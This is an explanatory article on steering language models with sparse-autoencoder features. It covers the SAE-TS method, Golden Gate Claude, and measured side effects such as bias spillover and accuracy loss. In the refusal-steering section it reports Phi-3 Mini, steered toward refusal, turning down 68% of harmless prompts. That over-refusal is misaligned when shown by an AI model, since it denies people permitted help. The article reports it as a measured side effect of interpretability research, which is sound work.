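# SAE-Targeted Steering and the side effects of steering with sparse autoencoder features

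## How sparse autoencoder features came to be used for steering

SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS) is a method for controlling what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) proposed it in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* as an improvement on an older, simpler practice. That practice uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's activity into thousands or millions of "features", many of which people can label, such as weddings or bugs in computer code. To push a model toward weddings, a researcher finds the wedding feature and increases its strength. The researcher then has to measure whether the model writes about weddings and what else changes in its text.

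### The residual stream and its dictionary

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream only carries information between layers, and what one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this, because a vector that an experimenter adds halfway up the stack is available to all later layers, along with what the model itself has added.

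Reading the stream is harder than adding to it. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and the individual numbers have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses: that concepts correspond to directions in the space, and that a model fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both hold, the stream at any moment should be a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

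An SAE is an attempt to find that stock. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the residual stream and computes one number per feature, the feature's activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few that remain:

$$\hat{x} = f(x)W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, written $d_i$. The decoder starts from a fixed offset $b_{dec}$ and adds each active feature's direction multiplied by that feature's activation.

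Training pulls the SAE two ways: the rebuilt vector should be close to the original, and few features should be active. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$$

where the second term counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, had up to about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves a good deal that the dictionary misses.

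This formula rewards the autoencoder for describing the residual stream with few active features. It does not measure how later layers use a given direction or what text the model then writes.

### Where the labels come from

Training produces numbered features without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. For one feature in their largest SAE, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature also activated on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was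 trained only on text.

They also checked the label against a larger sample of roughly 1,000 activations by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text fitted the proposed description. Where the feature was strongly active, the fit was very good. Checking the reverse, whether the feature is active on *every* text about its concept, was harder because it requires an unbiased supply of such texts.

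Much of the literature uses "feature" both for an entry in an SAE's dictionary and for a concept that the model supposedly represents. This makes it easy to assume that an entry active on text about bridges is the model's concept of a bridge. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts.

### Adding a vector

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. At some layer $l$, the experimenter replaces the residual stream vector $h_l$ with

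$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha v$$

and lets the model carry on from there. The vector $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering scale. The experimenter usually repeats the addition at many token positions, often all of them. No weights change, and setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back the ordinary model. What remains is to find a good $v$, and in 2024 researchers mostly got it from one of two places.

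The first is a set of contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". One letter shows the behaviour they wanted and the other its opposite. They recorded the activations $a_L$ at the answer letter in layer $L$, subtracted, and averaged over the dataset $D$:

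$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the question and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two answers. The pair differs only in the answer, so the subtraction is meant to cancel whatever is unrelated to the behaviour. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They tested it by giving Llama 2 the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. Adding twice the vector made Llama 2 call this a great idea, while subtracting twice the vector made it decline to agree and mention sugar and fat. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, so they kept the range small.

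This is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Chalnev and colleagues use a looser version, in which they average activations over prompts and token positions for a set of positive prompts and a set of negative ones, then take the difference.

The second source of steering vectors is the SAE. One picks a feature by its label and uses its decoder direction as the steering vector, so that $v = d_i$. This is called naive feature steering because the choice rests only on the label. It needs no example pairs, and the dictionary may contain concepts that nobody would have thought to write pairs for. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs as tools for developing language models, still describes adding a scaled feature direction as a common form of feature steering, although it chooses the feature by comparing activations on positive and negative examples.

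Clamping is closely related to adding. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, set one feature's activation to a chosen value $c$, and added the error back unchanged. This changes the stream by $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$, so clamping also moves it along the decoder direction, but by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. If the feature was inactive, clamping it to $c$ is the same as adding $c\,d_i$.

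They usually had to clamp a feature beyond any value it took on real text to see interesting effects. They suspected this was because several related features are active together in ordinary text, whereas steering changes only one. If so, feature steering tends to put the model into states that ordinary text seldom or never produces. They mostly tried settings between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly.

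### Golden Gate Claude

The bridge feature made the technique famous. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

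People found this promising because researchers had picked out one direction among millions, labelled it from the texts that activated it, and turned it up, and the model's behaviour changed to match the label. They had not mentioned the bridge in a prompt or trained the model on texts about it. Anthropic called it "a precise, surgical change" and said the same techniques could alter the strength of features for dangerous code or deception, which might help make models safer.

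The paper also had stronger evidence than the demonstration. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero. Clamping it high made the model report an error in correct code, while clamping it to a negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the code would have produced without it. The feature's effects fit its label in both directions, which is less likely to be chance.

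It was less clear how features compared with other steering vectors. Templeton and colleagues chose seven cases because feature steering had worked in them, and for each they built another steering vector from a few positive and negative examples. These vectors did about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. The choice of cases favored the features, as did the small number of examples. The researchers said that with more data the other method might do as well or better.

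### From detecting to producing

Amplifying a feature that detects a concept sometimes produces that concept, and these successes invited the inference that it generally would. That does not follow, because a feature's label describes what activates it, while the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction.

The difference appears in the SAE's formulas. The encoder computes a feature's activations, which determine its label, but the steering vector comes from the decoder. The encoder and decoder have separate weights. Lieberum and colleagues initialize them as transposes of each other, then let them diverge during training.

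A more basic reason to expect mismatches between a feature's label and its steering effect is that language models are trained to predict the next token. A model can use the information that a word is of type A to raise the probability of whatever tends to follow such words. For example, suppose a feature is active on the word "Dear" at the top of a letter. Anyone reading the passages that activate it most strongly would label it "Dear". But the feature would be most useful to later layers for predicting a name, so amplifying it might fill the page with names, even though the label accurately describes what activates it.

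For each example feature, Templeton and colleagues set out to show separately that the concept is present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in a relevant way. They warn in their methods appendix that a feature could respond to something consistently "and then have no function". Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics. It stated more bluntly that the researchers had chosen the features by the contexts that activate them, and that there was no inherent reason for those contexts to match the features' effects. Later papers named the distinction, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) did with "input features" and "output features". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) treats it as settled that labels drawn from activations can fail a causal test.

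For a label to be a safe guide to steering, amplifying its feature should produce what the label describes and little else, across contexts and steering scales. We call such a feature *causally clean*. A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that steering with a feature can produce the intended change, but little evidence that it changes nothing else, because people who chat with the model notice its obsession with the bridge and can't easily see what else has shifted. In the tests of the 29 features, researchers raised a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from the lowest to the highest setting in the usable range. The model's score for gender bias rose by 10%, and its score for age bias rose by 13%. The rise in age bias was a side effect, meaning a change other than the intended one, and nothing in the label indicated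 it.

Anthropic found that steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's score on a test of general knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. If the factors are in the same units as the earlier paper's, the bridge setting of ten is well outside it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which the effect of steering varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

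### The November 2024 study

Joint first authors Sviatoslav Chalnev and Matthew Siu did this work during MATS 6.0, a round of a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Their co-author Arthur Conmy was one of the Google DeepMind researchers who produced *Gemma Scope*, whose SAEs the study uses.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* was first submitted on 4 November 2024 and revised on 21 November. A GitHub user had found a bug in the code for CAA, one of the two methods used as baselines in the paper, and the authors fixed it and regenerated the results. CAA scores from the first version are therefore out of date.

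Chalnev and colleagues ask how to tell what a steering vector will do to a model's text, and whether that knowledge can help build better vectors. They introduce a way to measure the effects of any steering vector by using the SAE to compare steered text with unsteered text. Their second method, SAE-TS, uses these measurements to build a vector that targets one chosen feature.

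## Measurements of what steering on one feature changes

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of steering with each of the 16,384 features in one SAE. They steered at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, a small model.

### Reading the steered text

For each feature, they added its decoder direction to the residual stream at layer 12 and let the model write 896 short texts of 32 tokens each, from an opening such as "Last night". They then fed the finished texts back through the model as far as layer 12, without the steering vector, and ran the SAE's encoder on the activation at every token position. Averaging over all texts and positions gives one number per feature. They did the same for texts from the unsteered model and subtracted:

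$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

The result, $y$, is a list of 16,384 feature effects. A positive entry means the feature is more active, on average, in text from the steered model. Each steered average is computed from 28,672 tokens, and the whole survey uses about 470 million.

The formula compares two sets of generated text and does not trace the steering vector's path through later layers. If a vector disturbs layers 13 to 26 without changing which words the model writes, its feature effects are zero. But indirect effects count in full. Once the model has written "bride", the words that follow from "bride" also enter the average.

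### Months, "say" and weddings

Feature 12904 is active on the names of months, and steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. Anyone labelling the feature from its top passages would probably write "months", but Chalnev and colleagues found on closer inspection that it is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year tends to come next. The table compares its five largest effects with those of two other features.

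| Rank | Month after a day (12904) | The word "say" (15874) | Wedding (4230) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clear pattern, 6810 (4.58) | No clear pattern, 6810 (1.57) | Wedding invitations and venues (2.42) |
| 2 | The number two (1.38) | No clear pattern, 7507 (1.48) | Wedding or marriage, 4230 itself (2.35) |
| 3 | Space before a number (1.31) | "Hello" (0.82) | No clear pattern, 7507 (1.06) |
| 4 | Last digit of a year (0.98) | Start of a sentence giving a plan (0.65) | No clear pattern, 14599 (0.86) |
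| 5 | Third digit of a year such as 2015 (0.98) | Existential reflection (0.55) | Marriage (0.74) |

Steering on the "say" feature raises a feature for "hello" and, slightly less, one for opening quotation marks, both of which come after "say". Steering on the wedding feature does roughly what the label suggests, since eight of its ten largest effects are on features for weddings, family or gatherings. However, the largest effect is on a neighbouring feature for invitations and venue planning, and features for family visits and famous couples also rise.

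The paper describes its month example as cherry-picked. The example shows that steering with a feature can have large effects on other features and almost no effect on the feature itself, but the paper doesn't report how many features behave this way. Not every mismatch is as easy to explain. Steering with a London feature at a scale of 120 produced sample texts that contained stray numbers and broken sentences and never mentioned London.

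Feature 6810 tops the month list, with more than three times the change of the runner-up. It is active on 45% of tokens, and the paper describes it in one place as having no clear pattern and in another as mostly copyright licences. It may rank so high partly because a feature that is active on nearly half of all tokens can move an average much further than a rare one can. Steering of any kind may also raise it. The paper later fits a linear function to predict feature effects. Its constant term gives the change to expect whatever the vector, and 6810 and 7507 are both among the largest entries in that term. The paper suggests that some of these features may respond to incoherent text, which steering produces more of. But the constant for 6810 is only 0.34, far short of the measured change of 4.58, so most of the largest effect in the paper's showcase example remains unexplained.

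### Side effect or real role

Year digits are a side effect if the aim is to make the model write about months, but they may be the best evidence available of what feature 12904 does. Like the imagined "Dear" feature, it may serve to predict what comes next, in this case a year. Steering switches it on at every position, even where no year would normally follow.

That reading is plausible, but adding a vector can't establish it, because a direction may have different effects under a strong, constant push than it does in ordinary text. A more direct test is to remove the feature on a real date and see whether the year becomes less likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removes other features in this way, at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B but with different SAEs, and records the change in the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token. Features associated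 with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, because the word to be copied differs each time. Such a feature can have a function without having any fixed content for steering to add, so a strange steering result is weak evidence that a feature has no function.

Researchers can also use feature effects to find related features. Early in the project, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature in the older Gemma 1 2B, repeatedly searched for features with similar effects, and kept those that seemed to belong. They then repeated the search using similar decoder directions. The search by effects found 16 features and the search by decoder directions found seven, with five in common. Only the search by effects found features for the bride and groom, the ceremony, the venue and the in-laws, while only the search by decoder directions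 found parents and siblings. The researchers tested one group and sorted it by hand, knowing which method they were using. Still, the result suggests that two features can have quite different decoder directions but similar effects on the text, in which case the angle between the directions is a poor guide to what steering will do.

### Why not encode the vector itself?

Writing tens of thousands of tokens to interpret one vector takes a lot of compute. A possible shortcut is to pass the steering vector directly to the SAE's encoder and see which features activate, since the vector lies in the same space as the model's activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a CAA vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 4888 activated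 most strongly, at 95.04.

They then encoded an all-zero vector. Feature 4888 ranked first again, at 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same. A steering vector is so much shorter than a normal activation that the encoder's fixed offset, $b_{enc}$, dominates the result. The features that seemed to describe corrigibility therefore mostly reflected this offset.

Scaling the vector up to a normal length doesn't help. Real activations share a component regardless of the text, and this component is strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888. The SAE has learned an offset of 86.20 to cancel it. The subtraction in CAA removes the shared component, so the uncancelled offset makes the feature appear very active.

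Fixing the first fault would not fix the second, which is that SAE feature activations cannot be negative, while a difference between two sets of activations naturally has negative parts. Of the features active on either the positive or the negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The encoder gives these features zero activation when it decomposes the difference. Worse, a push away from one feature can appear as a push toward another that points in nearly the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues found this with features 14004 and 3517, the second of which hardly responded to either set of prompts.

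Measuring features on the generated text avoids both faults. The encoder receives activations that the model produces while processing text, so they have their usual length and shared component. The subtraction happens after encoding, so a feature that steering suppresses gets a negative entry in $y$. For contrastive vectors, Mayne and colleagues similarly propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting.

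The SAE can't detect a change for which it has no feature, and badly degraded text may be unlike anything it saw in training. Also, 32 tokens of free writing can't show whether the model still knows a subject such as chemistry. Each measurement covers only one steering scale, and effects can vary widely between scales. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tests one feature of Qwen3-1.7B, labelled as the disclaimer that the speaker is an AI, at a range of scales. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained the disclaimer. At a scale of 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced it, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimer was gone altogether. A list of effects measured at one of these scales would have been a poor guide to the others.

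### Testing the model on something else

Several groups have steered a model and then given it tests that have no obvious connection with the feature. In its study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic used two tests of knowledge and two sets of questions on social bias and politics. Besides the spillover from gender to age bias, it found that turning up a feature labelled as pro-life and anti-abortion, from a factor of −5 to 5, raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. This was more than the 3.9% change from a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs.

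Ordinary prompts also shift a model's immigration answers along with its stance on abortion, which suggests that the SAE is not to blame for mixing up the two topics. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, reports that the model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when a prompt told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when a prompt told it that it generally opposed abortion. Neither prompt mentioned immigration. The opinions probably go together in the text that the model learned from, and a model that takes on one also takes on the other, whether through steering or a prompt.

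Some side effects were beneficial. Steering on either of two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories of the bias test, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on that test. This design can show clearly whether steering on a given feature changes a given score. But it can only find side effects that the chosen tests measure, and 29 features out of millions can't show what is typical. Anthropic steered the model while it processed the question as well as while it answered, so some of the changes may come from distorting how the model processed the question.

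A language model used as a judge can detect a wider range of changes than a fixed test. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, steered a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They used a second language model to compare each steered report with the unsteered one, giving one score for changes to the intended finding and another for all other significant changes. The second score matters at least as much as the first in a medical report. They report mixed success that depended on the feature. Because the judge compares only the two reports, this method can't show why an unrelated finding changed.

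### What refusal costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) report the most striking losses in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They collected the features that were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped candidates to a high value, and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently. Because they chose the feature for its effect on refusals, a bad label can't explain the losses.

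On one benchmark, clamping the feature to 12 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 96% and refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 68%. More surprisingly, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. The researchers checked these answers for refusals and found none. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose C disproportionately often. A gentler clamp of 10 still lowered MMLU accuracy by about ten points.

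To check whether the losses were specific to the refusal feature, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy and saw losses that were sometimes larger. The model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B, steered toward refusal with its own SAE, lost nearly nine points on MMLU. The losses are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one feature or one model. But the experiments compared only SAE features, so we don't know whether steering equally hard in any direction would have done the same harm.

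*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* provides part of the missing control. It compares suppressing three features at once in Qwen3-1.7B with applying random directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount. Recipes and repair instructions collapsed into placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases with the features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions also cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. This suggests that the size of the distortion does some damage regardless of direction, but that the direction matters as well.

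### Is it the behaviour or the steering?

Being funny might itself make a model worse at answering law questions. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the harm done by steering by comparing two ways of asking for the same behaviour. The study used 171 MMLU questions and 14 instructions, such as to be humorous, concise or empathetic. The model received each instruction either in its prompt or through Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written request into a set of feature changes.

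On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 64.1% without instructions, 66.2% with prompting and 46.3% with Auto Steer. A judge rated coherence on a five-point scale at 4.62 with prompting and 2.24 with Auto Steer. The 70-billion-parameter model degraded less, but its accuracy was still 13.5 points lower with Auto Steer than with prompting. Auto Steer did produce somewhat more of the requested behaviour than prompting, scoring 3.34 against 2.98 on the smaller model.

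The comparison makes it unlikely that the behaviours themselves caused the drop in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the effect of steering on a single feature, because Auto Steer changes several together. The researchers also used only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have kept most of the effect with a smaller loss of accuracy. They counted answers without the required tag as wrong, so some of the measured drop reflects formatting errors.

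There is some evidence that gentler steering can have much smaller side effects. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects features whose activity while the model is answering correlates with correct answers, and sets each feature's strength to its average activity on those correct answers. With one feature per layer, MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2 2B rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. Because the features were selected to improve accuracy, this rise doesn't show an absence of side effects. About a fifth of the answers that changed got worse, compared with two fifths after fine-tuning. A better check is to try features on a test they weren't selected for. Features chosen for one part of the bias test raised MMLU accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, from 14.0% to 11.0%. Steering at natural strength doesn't necessarily ruin a model's general knowledge, but it still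 has side effects that some tests miss.

### Predicting the mess in advance

All these designs find side effects after the fact. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks whether cheap statistics could identify troublesome features before anyone steers with them. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan adds the decoder direction once, at the last token of a passage, and measures two things. The first is stability, or whether the push moves the logits the same way in different passages:

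$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_f|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}_f} \left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_f$ is the set of passages, $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits for passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change. A value of 1 means that every change lies along one line. The second measure, spread, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold. Duan usually divides this number by the size of the change in the logits. Spread captures the activity inside the network that feature effects leave out.

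The predictors include how crowded the decoder directions are around the feature's own, how often the feature is active together with others, and which tokens its direction favours. In all four models, they predicted better than the feature's activation frequency alone. Rank correlation, averaged over eight measures, rose by 0.39 to 0.45 in three of the models and by 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B. Duan then used the predictions to pick clean and messy features and tested them on new passages. In GPT-2-small, the clean group had lower spread and higher stability. In Gemma-2-2B, its spread was only slightly lower (0.433 against 0.450) and its stability was no better. Stability was around 0.2 for both groups in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2-small.

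The main difficulty is that Duan steers at a scale of 1.0, while the London texts of Chalnev and colleagues came from a scale of 120. A feature that behaves well at a small scale may not at a large one, and in GPT-2-small the advantage in spread had already faded at a scale of 2.0. The study also doesn't have the models generate text, so it can't show whether a wide spread in later layers would change the text in a way a reader would notice. For Gemma-2-2B in particular, these statistics are a poor substitute for steering the model and reading its output.

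## Targeted steering: how the vector is built and how it scored

To build SAE-TS, Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 vectors, measured how each one changed the SAE feature activations, and fitted a linear function that predicts these changes from the steering vector. To steer toward a feature, they use this function to find the vector that should raise that feature most.

### Fitting the effect approximator

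The 50,000 vectors are decoder directions from a larger SAE for the same layer, with about 65,000 features. The smaller SAE, with 16,384 features, measures their effects. At the same steering scale, one vector might have almost no effect while another ruined the text, so the researchers scaled each vector until it raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.5. This loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 means that this probability typically falls to about 61% of its former value. If each vector was tested on the same 896 short texts as in the survey of single features, the dataset required about 1.4 billion tokens of generated text.

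The function fitted to these data is the effect approximator:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

Here $x$ is the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the list of predicted feature effects. The matrix $M$ has one column per feature, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise the mean squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the measured effects $y$.

The predicted effect on feature $j$ is $x \cdot M_j + b_j$, where $M_j$ is the feature's column. Among all vectors of length 1, the one that points along $M_j$ makes this number largest. SAE-TS takes that direction and subtracts a correction:

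$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \lambda\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

The researchers then normalise $s$ to length 1. They set $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments, which gives the correction the same length as the target direction.

The correction is meant to cancel the changes that $b$ predicts for every vector, and $Mb$ is the sum of the columns of $M$ weighted by those changes. Most entries of $b$ are close to zero. The largest, −0.97, is for a feature that responds very strongly to the start-of-text marker, and another large one, −0.41, is for a feature active on repeated patterns.

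### A toy example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three features. Let the columns of $M$ be $M_1 = (3, 4)$, $M_2 = (0, 2)$ and $M_3 = (1, 0)$, and let $b = (0, 0, 1)$. Feature 1 is the target.

Dividing $M_1$ by its length, 5, gives the target direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Since only feature 3 has a constant, $Mb$ is $M_3 = (1, 0)$. Subtracting this from the target direction gives $(-0.4, 0.8)$, which scales to about $(-0.45, 0.89)$ at length 1. The table shows the predicted effects without the constant. The last row uses the pseudoinverse, a standard way to find the vector whose predicted effects come closest to "raise feature 1 and change nothing else".

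| Steering vector | Feature 1 (target) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target direction alone (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| SAE-TS (−0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | 1.79 | −0.45 |
| Pseudoinverse (0.95, 0.32) | 4.11 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The correction reduces the total change in feature 3, including the constant, from 1.6 to 0.55. But it also removes more than half of the effect on the target and increases the effect on feature 2. The formula doesn't limit the effect on feature 2, because $M_2$ appears in neither term. The real residual stream has far more dimensions, so the correction need not weaken the effect on the target as much there. The formula still doesn't directly minimise the effects on other features, although the paper's abstract describes SAE-TS as targeting features "while minimizing unintended side effects".

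### Why it might work anyway

Chalnev and colleagues recognise this and offer an explanation based on how they scaled the training vectors. Suppose two directions raise the wedding feature equally per unit of scale, but one also disturbs many other features and reaches the loss limit at a scale of 25, while the cleaner one reaches it at 100. If effects grow in proportion to scale, the cleaner direction shows four times the wedding effect in the data. The approximator receives both vectors at length 1, so the fit ascribes the difference to their directions, and the wedding column of $M$ points more toward the cleaner one. The column therefore reflects other effects, but only through the total damage to the model's predictions.

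This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, which would require fitting a second approximator to vectors that all had the same scale. The experiments also keep $\lambda$ at 1, so they can't show how well the target direction would do alone, or whether subtracting the same correction from an ordinary decoder direction would help just as much.

The pseudoinverse averaged 0.120 on the paper's tests, against 0.360 for SAE-TS, and scored almost zero on one topic. It seems the more principled choice because it takes all 16,384 predicted effects into account, but that is probably also why it scored worse. Many of those predictions are small and noisy, and inverting a matrix fitted to noisy data tends to amplify the noise.

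### The scores

The test covered nine topics. The researchers prompted the model with the words "I think" and added the steering vector at every token position. They collected 256 completions of 32 tokens for each vector and scale. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini rated each completion from 1 to 10 on whether it met the target, such as discussing a wedding, and again on whether it was coherent and grammatical. The researchers averaged each set of ratings, rescaled the averages from 0 to 1, and multiplied them to get the Behavioral\*Coherence score. They compared the methods by their best score at any scale.

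| Topic | Naive, 2B | CAA, 2B | SAE-TS, 2B | Naive, 9B | CAA, 9B | SAE-TS, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Christian | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.155 | 0.316 | 0.277 |
| Conspiracy | 0.232 | 0.375 | 0.373 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
| French | 0.059 | 0.268 | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.320 | 0.420 |
| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.314 |
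| Love | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.423 | 0.116 | 0.337 | 0.271 |
| Praise | 0.265 | 0.133 | 0.284 | 0.374 | 0.197 | 0.519 |
| Want to die | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.127 |
| Wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 | 0.285 | 0.222 | 0.549 |
| **Average** | **0.129** | **0.217** | **0.360** | **0.218** | **0.253** | **0.338** |

These scores are better than they look because unsteered Gemma-2-2B scores only 0.64 for coherence. A vector that always produced the intended topic without reducing coherence would therefore score about 0.64. However, multiplying two averages can overstate how well a method works. If half the texts were on topic but incoherent and the other half were coherent but off topic, the score could be around 0.25 even though no text was both on topic and coherent.

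SAE-TS convincingly outperforms naive feature steering. It scores higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons, often by a wide margin, and both methods target the same SAE features. The evidence that SAE-TS outperforms CAA is weaker. On the 9B model, CAA leads on four topics and roughly ties on anger, and SAE-TS has the higher average because of its scores on French, London, praise and weddings. Without London, its lead over CAA shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10 on the smaller model and from 0.08 to 0.06 on the larger one.

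### London

London is the most striking case because the other two methods failed almost completely. On the smaller model, even CAA's sample texts hardly mentioned the city. SAE-TS worked best at a scale of 100, where one text placed photographs in the National Portrait Gallery and another described a family home in north London.

Above a scale of 160, the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, and ran words together. The rating for mentioning London stayed above 0.9. Even at the best scale, one of the four published samples is about the fashion scene in New York. So the London vector has a side effect of its own, which would not lower either rating in a fluent text that also mentioned London.

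SAE-TS can only target features in the SAE used to measure the effects, and the SAE for the 9B model had no feature that was active only on London. The researchers instead used a mixture of three features, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom, which still scored 0.314.

Rotation steering is meant to get around this limit. It uses a single rotation, computed from $M$ and the decoder directions, that best aligns the whole set of decoder directions with the matching columns of $M$. The same rotation can then be applied to the decoder direction of any feature from any SAE for that layer, including features too rare to measure, before subtracting the usual correction. On Gemma-2-2B this averaged 0.312 and beat SAE-TS on four topics, though it scored only 0.087 on the Christian topic. If one rotation recovers most of the gain, the difference between a feature's decoder direction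 and the vector that produces its concept may be partly the same for every feature. Part of the gain could also come from the correction, which both methods share.

### Did side effects go down?

The paper never directly compares the side effects of the three methods, although its measurement would have made this easy. The researchers could have listed the feature effects of the SAE-TS wedding vector beside those of the naive and CAA vectors and counted the unrelated features each one changed. Instead, they report topic and coherence scores. Those scores would fall if a vector broke the grammar or produced year digits when the goal was months, but not if it kept the text fluent and on topic while changing its opinions or facts.

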